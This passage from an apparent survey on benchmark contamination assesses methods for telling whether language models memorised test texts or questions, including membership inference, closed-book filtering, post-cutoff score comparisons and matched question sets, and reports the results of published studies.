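A detector that labels new writing as unseen is a serious problem for benchmarks made from new text, because it will usually label a recent novel as unseen even if the novel has leaked into the training data. To show that the detector works, a tester would need seen and unseen texts of the same age. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers randomly split a collection of text into training and test sets. But researchers still use the old collections. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new detection method on WikiMIA, although it also uses the texts that Duan and colleagues collected.

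Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, agree that many earlier successes of membership inference came from faulty test sets, but argue that the methods work when a tester combines evidence from many documents. One paragraph gives a very weak signal, but many that point the same way can add up to a strong one. This might suit a benchmark with dozens of novels, each with thousands of paragraphs. The tester would still need comparison texts of the same age, because combining many paragraphs also strengthens any signal that comes from their date.

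Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the problem was simply weak methods. They applied one of the strongest methods, which requires training many extra models for comparison. It detected training texts, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Their largest models had a billion parameters, and few benchmark designers could afford to repeat the test with a current model.

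Min-K% Prob also performs modestly in newer tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that it scores, on average, about 56 to 62 out of 100 on original texts, depending on their length, and 53 to 58 on paraphrases. Guessing would score about 50. At that level, the method can't reliably determine whether a model has seen a particular story.

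### Checking whether an example helps

CoDeC, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), tests a whole dataset instead of a single text. It measures how a model's confidence in one item changes when another item from the same dataset is added to the prompt. The added example should raise confidence if the dataset is new to the model, because it shows the dataset's format and style. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds less information and may disrupt recall.

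For each item, the tester first records the average log-probability of its tokens. The tester then puts a randomly chosen item from the dataset in front of it and measures the same tokens again. The change in confidence is:

Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The researchers average this over five random choices of example. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative, meaning that the example made the model less confident. For example, if the changes for a dataset of five items are +0.4, −0.1, +0.2, +0.3 and −0.2, two of the five are negative and the score is 40%.

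Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the datasets for *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, a study of mathematical reasoning. The datasets were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, MATH, which contains problems from high-school competitions, and iGSM, which contains problems generated by a program. For comparison, they included Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates both GSM8K and MATH.

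| Dataset | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14.9% | 45.9% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.3% | 28.2% | 78.1% |
| GSM8K+ (altered) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| iGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Pythia scores 14.9% on MATH even though it can't have seen the benchmark, which shows why a comparison model is necessary. Some of the competition problems may have been online earlier, but the much higher scores of the two newer models are still good evidence of contamination. Senatorov and colleagues also conclude that a model could solve much of MATH by recall. This doesn't follow, because the score is the percentage of items on which an example lowered the model's confidence, not the percentage whose answers the model knows.

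The zeros for GSM8K+ are harder to interpret. This dataset keeps each GSM8K word problem but changes what plus, minus, times and divide mean, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 28.2% to zero, although it had presumably not forgotten the original problems. Each altered problem includes its own definitions of the four operations, and seeing one example probably makes the format of the next much easier to predict.

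A famous novel with changed names might pass a CoDeC test for the same reason. The model would pick up the new names from an earlier extract and predict the next one more confidently, even if it remembered the whole plot. A low score for altered text is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the original.

### What a negative result proves

A model that fails all of these tests may still know the text. A model that can fill in 3% of the blanks in name cloze passages would get none of 100 right about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048. Testing more passages would help detect lower rates, but only for missing names, and a model can know that the butler is guilty without being able to complete a sentence about him. In Lee and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, for example, the model trained only on fan-wiki articles was much further behind at continuing passages than at answering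 questions.

A model may also have memorised the wording but not produce it. Cooper distinguishes memorised text, which is contained in a model's parameters, from the text a tester can extract by getting the model to write it, and explains that a tester can't extract everything a model has memorised. Developers also try to prevent their chatbots from reproducing copyrighted books, so a model may fail a continuation test because of those safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that further training can bring out memorised text that ordinary prompts do not. Cooper considers their main measure invalid because it counts matches of only five words, but agrees that further training can reveal memorised text.

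A designer can make a negative result more informative by running the same tests on a book the model almost certainly knows, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. If the model fails on this book too, the tests are too weak or the model's safeguards are blocking them. If it succeeds on *Alice* but does no better than chance on the new text, it probably hasn't memorised much of the new text's wording.

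For a text written after a model's release, the date is stronger evidence than any of these tests. The tests are more useful when the date is uncertain, or when a new collection might contain an old story, as Kelly Link's did. A positive result that guessing can't explain is a good reason to drop the text. After a negative result, the designer still needs a closed-book test of the benchmark's own questions.

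## Testing whether questions can be answered without the text

In a closed-book test, the tester asks the model every question twice, once with the source text and once without it. This tests the benchmark's questions directly instead of looking for traces of the source text in the model, so it can catch answers learned from a study guide as well as from the book. It requires only prompting the model.

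### Running the test

In a closed-book test, where the model isn't given the text, the prompt should still name the book. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about full-length novels, includes the title in every closed-book prompt. One of its generated questions is how many children Dr. Holmes has, which a model can hardly answer unless it knows that the novel is *Mrs. Dalloway*. The tester should also switch off web search, or the model may look the answer up.

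The tester then compares the closed-book score with the score expected from guessing and with the model's score when it has the text. Guessing is expected to score 25% on four-option questions and on minimal pairs, and close to zero on questions that the model answers in its own words. If the closed-book score is nearly the same as the score with the text, the text added little. Finally, the designer drops the questions the model answered without the text, or flags them and reports their scores separately.

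Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 40 right without the text and 68 with it. If the model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its closed-book score is c = r + (1 − r) × g, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. Solving for r gives:

r = (c − g) / (1 − g) = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

So the model recalled 20 answers and guessed another 20 correctly out of the remaining 80. If it also gets the 20 recalled answers right when it has the text, its accuracy on the rest is:

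(0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60

The model answered 48 of the other 80 questions correctly, so its score on questions it hadn't memorised was 60% rather than 68%. Some of those 48 answers may be lucky guesses.

### When the arithmetic misleads

This calculation assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer chooses evenly among the four options, but some options are usually less plausible than others. If the model can rule out one option in every question, its chance of guessing correctly rises to one in three. The same closed-book score of 40% then means it recalled only 10% of the answers, and its accuracy on the rest is 64%.

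The calculation also assumes that the model recalls the same answers with and without the text, but the text can prompt recall. A model may not recall which character lied about a letter until it is given the start of the scene, and then recall both the scene and a study guide's explanation of it. If the text prompts ten more answers in this way, recall accounts for 30 of the 68 correct answers, and accuracy on the other 70 questions falls to 54% (38 correct).

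The SynthWorlds results suggest that memorised facts sometimes interfere with reading, so a model might answer a question correctly from memory but incorrectly when given the text. A closed-book score is therefore only a rough guide to how much memory contributed to the score with the text.

### Closed-book scores on NovelQA

Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *NovelQA* on 2,305 questions about 89 novels, 65 of them in the public domain. Most of the people who wrote the questions and answers were university students of English. GPT-4 wrote three wrong options for each question, and the researchers checked them by hand. The models, which date from late 2023 and early 2024, answered each question both by choosing an option and in their own words. The middle column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the multiple-choice scores.

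| Model | Multiple choice, no novel | Multiple choice, with novel | Recalled share (formula) | Own words, no novel | Own words, with novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8% | 66.8% | 35.7% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | 33.6% | 43.5% | 11.4% | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | 33.1% | 49.2% | 10.7% | 15.5% | 32.4% |

GPT-4 scored only 11 points lower on the multiple-choice questions when it didn't have the novel. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had absorbed significant parts of the novels in training. The questions that models answered in their own words give better evidence for this, because a model can rarely guess a name or an event without options to choose from. GPT-4 answered about a third of these correctly without the novel.

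The formula gives a higher figure for GPT-4, 47.9%. The options may have helped it recognise answers it couldn't produce unaided, which is still a form of memory, or let it take the shortcut of eliminating implausible ones. These scores don't distinguish between the two. For the InternLM2 models, the formula gives a lower figure than the answers in their own words, so it is clearly imprecise.

The scores with the text are also hard to interpret. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens, but GPT-4 accepted only 128,000, so the researchers cut the end off any novel that was too long. When the evidence for a question came after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 got 59.2% of the multiple-choice questions and 32.0% of the free answers right, about the same as its overall closed-book scores, probably because the evidence was often missing from the prompt. When the evidence came earlier, it got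 83.2% and 53.6%. The 11-point difference therefore understates how much GPT-4 gained from the text it could read.

### SagaScale's filter

Du and colleagues used a closed-book test to decide which questions to keep. They collected 77 English and 26 Chinese novels and had DeepSeek-R1 write 11,584 questions about them, based on matching passages from the novels and plot summaries from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

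The researchers then filtered the questions in three steps. First, GPT-4o searched the web to check the answers. Next, the researchers dropped questions whose keywords returned relatively few Google results, because they wanted questions that real readers might ask. Finally, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to answer each question without the book, and the researchers removed any question that at least one of them answered correctly.

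The three filters together removed 10,460 questions, or 90%, and left 1,124. The researchers don't give a separate figure for the closed-book filter, but report that it removed most of the original questions. The models had very likely trained on the same encyclopedia articles that DeepSeek-R1 used to write the questions, which would help explain this. Dropping questions with few search results probably left a larger share that models could answer from memory, because it favoured the parts of a plot that people discuss online.

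The filter worked fairly well. In a new closed-book test on the remaining questions, 12 models scored between 3.8% and 11.7%. They answered in their own words, so guessing would score close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% without the novels and 79.6% with them. Correcting for recall lowers the second score only slightly, to 77%.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four filtering models, so it had already failed all the questions it now answered correctly. A single attempt can miss a question that a model would get right half the time, and the model that grades the answers can also be inconsistent.

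### Correct answers that don't come from memory

A model can also get closed-book answers right by using common sense or genre conventions, or by ruling out weak wrong options. Language exams contain many questions that can be answered this way. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports that small systems trained to answer exam questions without seeing the passages got between 48.6% and 51.4% right at every level, from intermediate (B1) to the most advanced (C2). With the passages, scores ranged from 90.4% at B1 to 56.9% at C1, the second-highest level, where having the passage added only 5.5 points.

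*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes such results partly to poorly designed wrong options. It proposes finding weak questions by measuring the "effective number of options", which reflects how confident a model is without the passage. The number is four if the model gives four options equal probability, and close to one if it is nearly certain of its answer. A designer can then rewrite the options for questions with a low number.

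Sometimes a model can answer correctly without even seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter for legal multiple-choice questions that shows Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders. The model chose correctly all eight times for 1,419 items, while chance would produce fewer than one such item. It must have either memorised these items or found clues to the answer in the options.

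Designers can estimate how much such shortcuts contribute by running a closed-book test on text that no model can have seen. Leaked text can't explain a score above chance on this test. The questions need to be of the same kind, ideally by the same writers. The closed-book score on the unseen text then replaces 25% as the chance level in the formula.

Suppose the model that scored 40% on questions about famous novels scores 31% on similar questions about unpublished stories. The estimated share of answers it recalled is then (0.40 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 13%, instead of 20%. The baseline is much higher for some kinds of question. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.6% on NeoQA's multi-hop questions about invented events, so a similar closed-book score on real news wouldn't show that the news had leaked into the training data.

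*RECON* (Arya, 2026) has 1,604 questions about 24 criminal, medical and financial case files. A program invents the facts, and a language model turns them into prose. Arya asked three models every question without showing them the files, and flagged the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly.

The models can't have answered any of the 190 questions from leaked case files, but they may have answered many by luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least two would be right 15.6% of the time. The chance rate on RECON is probably lower, because some of its questions are harder to guess, such as putting events in order, and models can decline to answer. Without knowing that rate, we can't tell how many of the 190 questions a model could answer by common sense.

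*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests how models search collections of documents. It tries to separate luck from memory by taking the questions that models answered without the documents, setting aside yes-or-no questions and choices between two named options, and counting the rest as memorised. This removes the easiest guesses, but a name or number that a model worked out from common sense would still count as memorised.

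### What a filter removes and what it leaves

A stricter filter removes more leaked questions but also more good ones. The table compares three rules, assuming four options per question and independent attempts. The middle column gives the chance of removing a question the model knows nothing about. The last column gives the chance of removing a half-remembered question, which the model gets right on 50% of attempts.

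| Rule for removing a question | Unknown question | Half-remembered question |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four attempts correct | 68% | 94% |
| At least two of three correct | 16% | 50% |
| At least five of eight correct | 2.7% | 36% |

SagaScale uses the rule in the top row. That rule would be wasteful for multiple-choice questions, but it suits SagaScale because its models answer in their own words and can rarely guess correctly. Arya uses two out of three, and the legal benchmark uses five out of eight. The eight-attempt rule rarely discards a good question by chance, but it fails to catch many questions that a model only partly remembers.

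All three rules also remove questions whose answers never leaked but are easy to guess. If a careful reader could predict an answer from the situation, a model probably can too, and the filter can't distinguish a correct guess from a memorised answer. The remaining questions tend to have surprising answers, so they better test whether a model has read the text but are less representative of what readers would ask.

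Questions with wrong answer keys also tend to survive filtering, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the filter removes 600 of the others, the share of wrong keys rises from 2% to 5%. The designer should therefore check the answers again after filtering. SagaScale examined 100 of the surviving questions and found 95 fully correct.

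Filtering removes only the questions that the filtering models can answer without the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues filtered FictionalQA's questions with GPT-4o alone, so another model might find the remaining ones easier to guess. The legal benchmark reports closed-book results only for models that weren't used in the filtering, since the filtering models would naturally score low. In SagaScale, OpenAI's o1, which wasn't one of the filtering models, has the highest closed-book score, at 11.7%. This is only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.4%, so the filter seems to have worked on other models from the same period.

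Removing the questions that current models can answer without the text may not work for later models. A new model may have trained on more writing about a novel, or memorised more of the same writing, and so answer questions that every earlier model failed. The designer therefore has to repeat the closed-book test for each new model. Removing different questions each time would make the models' scores hard to compare, so it is better to keep the questions fixed and publish each model's closed-book score next to its score with the text.

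### Forcing an answer without reasoning

In mathematics, a model that has memorised an answer can still write out a convincing solution, which makes the memorisation hard to detect. Lan, Cao and colleagues therefore make models give the final answer immediately in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026). For open-weight models, they begin the reply with words that announce the final answer and let the model continue. For commercial models, they instruct the model to give only the answer.

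They then repeat the test with altered questions that require the same steps. In one original question, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. In the altered version, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook averages 270 pages. A model that can do the arithmetic without writing out the steps should do equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the answer should do better on the original.

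Qwen2.5-Math-7B is known to have trained on part of the MATH benchmark. Without reasoning, it got 49.3% of the original questions right but only 31.3% of the altered versions. It still got 43.1% when the researchers reworded the questions but kept the numbers, so it had learned more than the exact wording. On GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the model's training cutoff, it got 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the altered versions right.

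This difference disappeared when the model could write out its reasoning. On GSM8K training questions, which the model had also seen, it then scored 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the altered versions.

Lan and colleagues altered problems with numbers, which are easy to change without changing the difficulty. This is harder with novels, because the book determines the answers. A designer would need another fact of the same kind that is equally hard to find in the text but less likely to appear in summaries. Reasoning may also play a different role in a closed-book reading test, where the model has no text. On SagaScale's filtered questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 10.0% with reasoning and 4.0% without, so suppressing reasoning could make a model seem to remember less than it does. But the gap could also come from the filter, since Claude Opus 4 was one of the filtering models and may have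 run without reasoning.

### Reconstructing the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, reverse the usual test by giving a model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. They tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each generated question meant the same as the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

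On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. The researchers' further checks suggest that this gap does not come from having seen the questions before. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. Both runs found that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instructions told the models not to invent details about patients, which would have discouraged them from including any.

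A more convincing test compares models on the same question. Models that reconstructed a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than models that didn't, so the 7.4-point difference seems to come mostly from some questions being easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

The options did help the models in another way, probably by letting them recognise the right answer or rule out wrong ones. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked the models to answer in their own words, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because some questions make no sense without options, such as one that asks for the true statement about a particular molar.

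In a reading test, four character names as answer options may be enough to identify a famous novel, and a model that has learned the plot could then guess the question without having seen it. Reconstructing questions from their options is therefore better for finding options that reveal too much than for showing that a question has leaked.

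## Comparing scores on older and newer questions

A tester can also look for memorised answers by comparing a model's accuracy on benchmark questions written before and after its training cutoff. The model can't have memorised anything written after the cutoff, so if it is less accurate on the newer questions, it probably recalled some of the answers to the older ones. This drop in accuracy is called post-cutoff decay.

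The comparison requires a source that has published the same kind of material for years. Most benchmarks come out all at once, so all their questions fall on the same side of a given cutoff, and two benchmarks differ in much more than their dates. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) therefore used Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, and Project Euler, which publishes mathematical puzzles.

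*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems released since May 2023. On its problems from the website LeetCode, one DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from about 60% for those released in May 2023 to about zero for those released in September. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on LeetCode problems released from November 2023, just after its training cutoff. But neither model's accuracy changed much on problems from other websites, so something specific to LeetCode must have contributed to the drops, such as more copies of its solutions online or a change in its problems.

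### What else can change with the date

The inference works only if the older and newer questions are equally difficult, cover similar subjects and have equally plausible wrong options. If a quiz gets harder over time, accuracy will fall even for a model that has memorised nothing.

Even with perfectly matched questions, a model usually knows more about the period just before its cutoff than about later events. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this difference in knowledge alone can look like contamination. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised an outcome, but four of the five did better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half.

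Zhang and Stadie describe the problem with a simple equation:

observed error = error without leaked answers − reduction due to leaked answers

A tester can measure only the difference between the two scores, not how much of it comes from leaked answers. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions from before its cutoff wrong and 40% of the later ones. If it would have got 40% of the earlier questions wrong without any leaks, leaked answers account for all ten points of the difference. If the earlier questions were easier and it would have got 33% wrong, leaks account for only three points. Both cases produce the same scores, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

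A second model can help if its training cutoff is earlier than all the questions. Suppose this model's error rate rises from 50% to 54% between the same two periods. Memory can't explain that rise, so the tester subtracts those four points from the first model's ten and estimates that leaks account for six. This assumes that the change in the questions affects both models equally. A weak second model might fail nearly everything in both periods, in which case the tester would subtract too little and overestimate the effect of leaks.

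A similar problem affects a comparison in *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), which tested GPT-4o on programming tasks. In Java, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its accuracy in OCaml and Haskell was low throughout and hardly changed. The paper attributes this to the small amount of code in these two languages in training data. That is plausible, but a model that solves few of the earlier tasks also has less accuracy to lose if the later ones are harder.

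The tester can also check when scores drop. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there is better evidence of memorisation than a lower average over the whole later period. Zhang and Stadie used these methods and found one drop at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had done better on older questions.

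### GPT-4 Turbo on dated news quizzes

Before building NeoQA from invented news, Glockner and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could answer real news questions from memory, without any documents. They took 1,548 questions from RealTimeQA, a collection of weekly multiple-choice news quizzes, covering June 2022 to January 2024. They added 660 questions from the same quiz sources, up to September 2024.

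GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dropped sharply on quizzes from around March 2023 onward, although OpenAI gave December 2023 as the model's training data cutoff. On these newer quizzes, it still scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense helped it rule out some wrong answers.

The later scores can therefore serve as the chance level for the older quizzes. The safest scores to use are from after April 9, 2024, the date on the model version the researchers tested.

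Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have changed, but they still consider memory the main reason for the decline because all the models they tested showed the same downward trend. However, harder quizzes would also lower every model's score. A later decline in models with later cutoffs would be more convincing evidence. The questions the researchers added can't have caused the drop, since they start ten months after it.

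### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

The nine months between the drop and the stated cutoff are not unusual. *LLMLagBench* found that gpt-oss-120b's knowledge effectively ended in September 2023, although OpenAI stated a cutoff of July 2024.

*Dated Data* introduces the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the resource version that best matches a model's knowledge. To find it for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted the text of each version. The effective cutoff is the month whose versions the model predicted best.

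The RedPajama models had trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they best predicted versions from mid-2019. The researchers found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the training data were versions from before 2023. Many were old copies from web crawls. Programs for removing duplicates had missed copies with small differences, such as extra spaces. Models like Pythia matched their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020 much better, because their training data included that month's copy three times.

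Outdated copies explain less about gaps in a model's knowledge of news, since newspapers don't usually rewrite an article every month. With New York Times articles, the same method found effective cutoffs close to the expected dates. But a crawl made up mostly of old pages will still contain few reports about the last months before the cutoff. People also keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the latest events before a cutoff have the least coverage. Either could explain why GPT-4 Turbo knew little about the news after March 2023.

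A tester who divides questions at the stated cutoff may therefore underestimate the effect of memory. Suppose a model gets 70% right for months that its training data covers well, 50% for the thinly covered months just before the stated cutoff, and 50% for the months after it. If the two earlier periods have the same number of questions, their average is 60%, so the drop at the stated cutoff appears to be 10 points instead of 20. A tester looking for a sudden drop at that date would find none, because the drop happened earlier.

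### New arithmetic problems matched to old ones

Researchers can write a new set of questions to match an old one, instead of relying on questions that happen to have different dates. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1K, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

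Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded those with conflicting solutions. They also removed some problems so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8K. This left 57% of the original 2,108 problems. The work cost about $180,000.

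The researchers checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each set. They solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones on average, so the new set may be slightly easier.
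- They tested two models whose training data is older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found little difference between the sets. These models were too weak to solve many problems, so this is the least informative check.

The table shows some of the results from 2024. The last column gives the difference in scores between the two sets when the researchers used a prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

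| Model | GSM8K | GSM1K | Difference (points) | Difference with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
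| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The largest drop was eight points. Several families of smaller models, including Phi and most of the Mistral models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, showed little or no drop. Changing the prompt moved some differences by three or four points (last column), which is a reason not to read too much into any single figure.

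Memorisation only partly explains the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops without giving the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models, whose training data is known to include a few GSM8K problems, had hardly any drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also raise their scores by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. A matched new set therefore measures how much an old score is inflated, whatever the cause.

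A model whose score doesn't drop may still have seen GSM8K. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, so memory could have added at most about seven points to its score on equally difficult old ones. The researchers think strong models probably learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and that Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

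Novels would be much harder to match this closely. A writer can produce a new four-step arithmetic problem, but not a new novel as long, complicated and clearly written as *The Great Gatsby*.

### Model-written questions that show no drop

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn theorems from research papers into questions with a single exact answer. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) noticed that models scored no worse on questions from papers published after their training cutoff, even though they had probably trained on many of the earlier papers, which were public. They repeated the experiment on a larger scale and revised their paper in 2026.

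They collected 20,277 papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions that needed more than five steps of reasoning, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate ones. After a manual check, 1,643 questions remained, 787 in physics and 856 in mathematics. The table shows the average monthly accuracy of eight models before and after their cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics, before / after | Change (points) | Mathematics, before / after | Change (points) |
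|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct 2023 | 21.1% / 22.7% | +1.6 | 32.8% / 35.0% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Jul 2024 | 21.8% / 26.2% | +4.4 | 33.0% / 35.8% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug 2024 | 21.6% / 26.7% | +5.1 | 27.9% / 29.4% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 33.3% / 39.2% | +5.9 | 39.3% / 42.4% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | 15.1% / 15.5% | +0.4 | 24.4% / 19.2% | −5.2 |
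| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 14.3% / 16.8% | +2.5 | 19.2% / 23.3% | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | Oct 2023 | 31.3% / 36.2% | +4.9 | 49.1% / 45.6% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | Jun 2024 | 36.8% / 40.5% | +3.7 | 48.8% / 50.4% | +1.6 |

Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 cases, and the average change across all 16 was an increase of 2.19 points. The researchers treated the 16 changes as independent and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78 points, which would make the rise statistically significant.

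The changes aren't independent, because all eight models answered the same questions. If the questions from the 2025 physics papers were easier, every model's physics score would rise. This may have happened, since all eight physics changes are positive and average 3.6 points, while the mathematics changes average only 0.8. With about 800 questions per subject, split evenly between older and newer, and an accuracy of 30%, a single change has a standard error of about three points. Averaging over models that share the questions reduces this error much less than averaging over independent samples would. The data show no general drop, but they are weak evidence of a real rise and don't rule out a small drop.

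An increase in easy questions could also hide the effect of memory. If the later questions were five points easier and the models lost three points because they could not recall the papers, accuracy would still rise by two points. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that a growing number of papers with trivial results may have made the later questions easier.

They also compared periods of two to five months on either side of each cutoff and again found no consistent drop. Short periods leave less time for the questions' difficulty to change. But if a model's knowledge of research papers becomes sparse well before its stated cutoff, it may have seen few of the papers from either period.

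### Blanks in the same papers

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source. They had o4-mini remove five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract, and the models being tested had to supply them. The researchers used 400 of their own papers and all the papers from RealMath, and tested different models on each set. The table gives the change in score after the cutoff, first according to a model that judged whether each answer was correct, then on ROUGE-L and BLEU, two measures of word overlap.

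| Papers | Model | Judged correct | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | o4-mini | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Their own | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.30 | −1.99 | −0.28 |
| Their own | Llama 4 Scout | −1.50 | −0.57 | +0.51 |
| RealMath | GPT-4o mini | −3.83 | −3.85 | −2.02 |
| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | −5.25 | −5.22 | −3.04 |
| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.54 | −4.98 | −6.60 |

Zhang, Dev and colleagues describe this as a sharp contrast with the model-written questions. The drops are clear on RealMath's papers but small on their own 400 papers. Those 400 gave about 2,000 blanks, so if the blanks are split evenly between older and newer papers, a change in judged accuracy has a standard error of at least two points. None of the three drops is much larger than that.

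The larger drops on RealMath's papers may have other causes. RealMath's mathematics papers come from mid-2022 and the winter of 2024–25, more than two years apart. Fields adopt new terms in that time, and a model can fill a blank with a familiar term more easily than with a new one, even if it has never read the abstract. The two kinds of question therefore do differ, but by less than the RealMath figures suggest.

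### What rewording changes

In another experiment, the researchers had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems. It changed the names, setting and test-case values, but the same algorithm still solved each problem. For example, a task about finding two numbers that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs.

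Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a model can't recognise the source of a question once another model has transformed it. If so, rewording should lower accuracy on the old problems and leave it unchanged on the new ones. If rewording instead makes the problems clearer, accuracy on the new ones should rise. Either effect would remove the drop in accuracy from old problems to new ones, so a tester has to look at the scores for each period as well as the difference between them.

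Lan and colleagues' results suggest that rewording doesn't always prevent recall, since it lowered accuracy on memorised problems much less than changing the numbers did. The LiveCodeBench experiment changed both the wording and the test values, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

In their third experiment, the researchers made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events, then had o4-mini reword the questions without changing the options or answers.

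| Model | Change after cutoff, original (points) | Change after cutoff, reworded (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |

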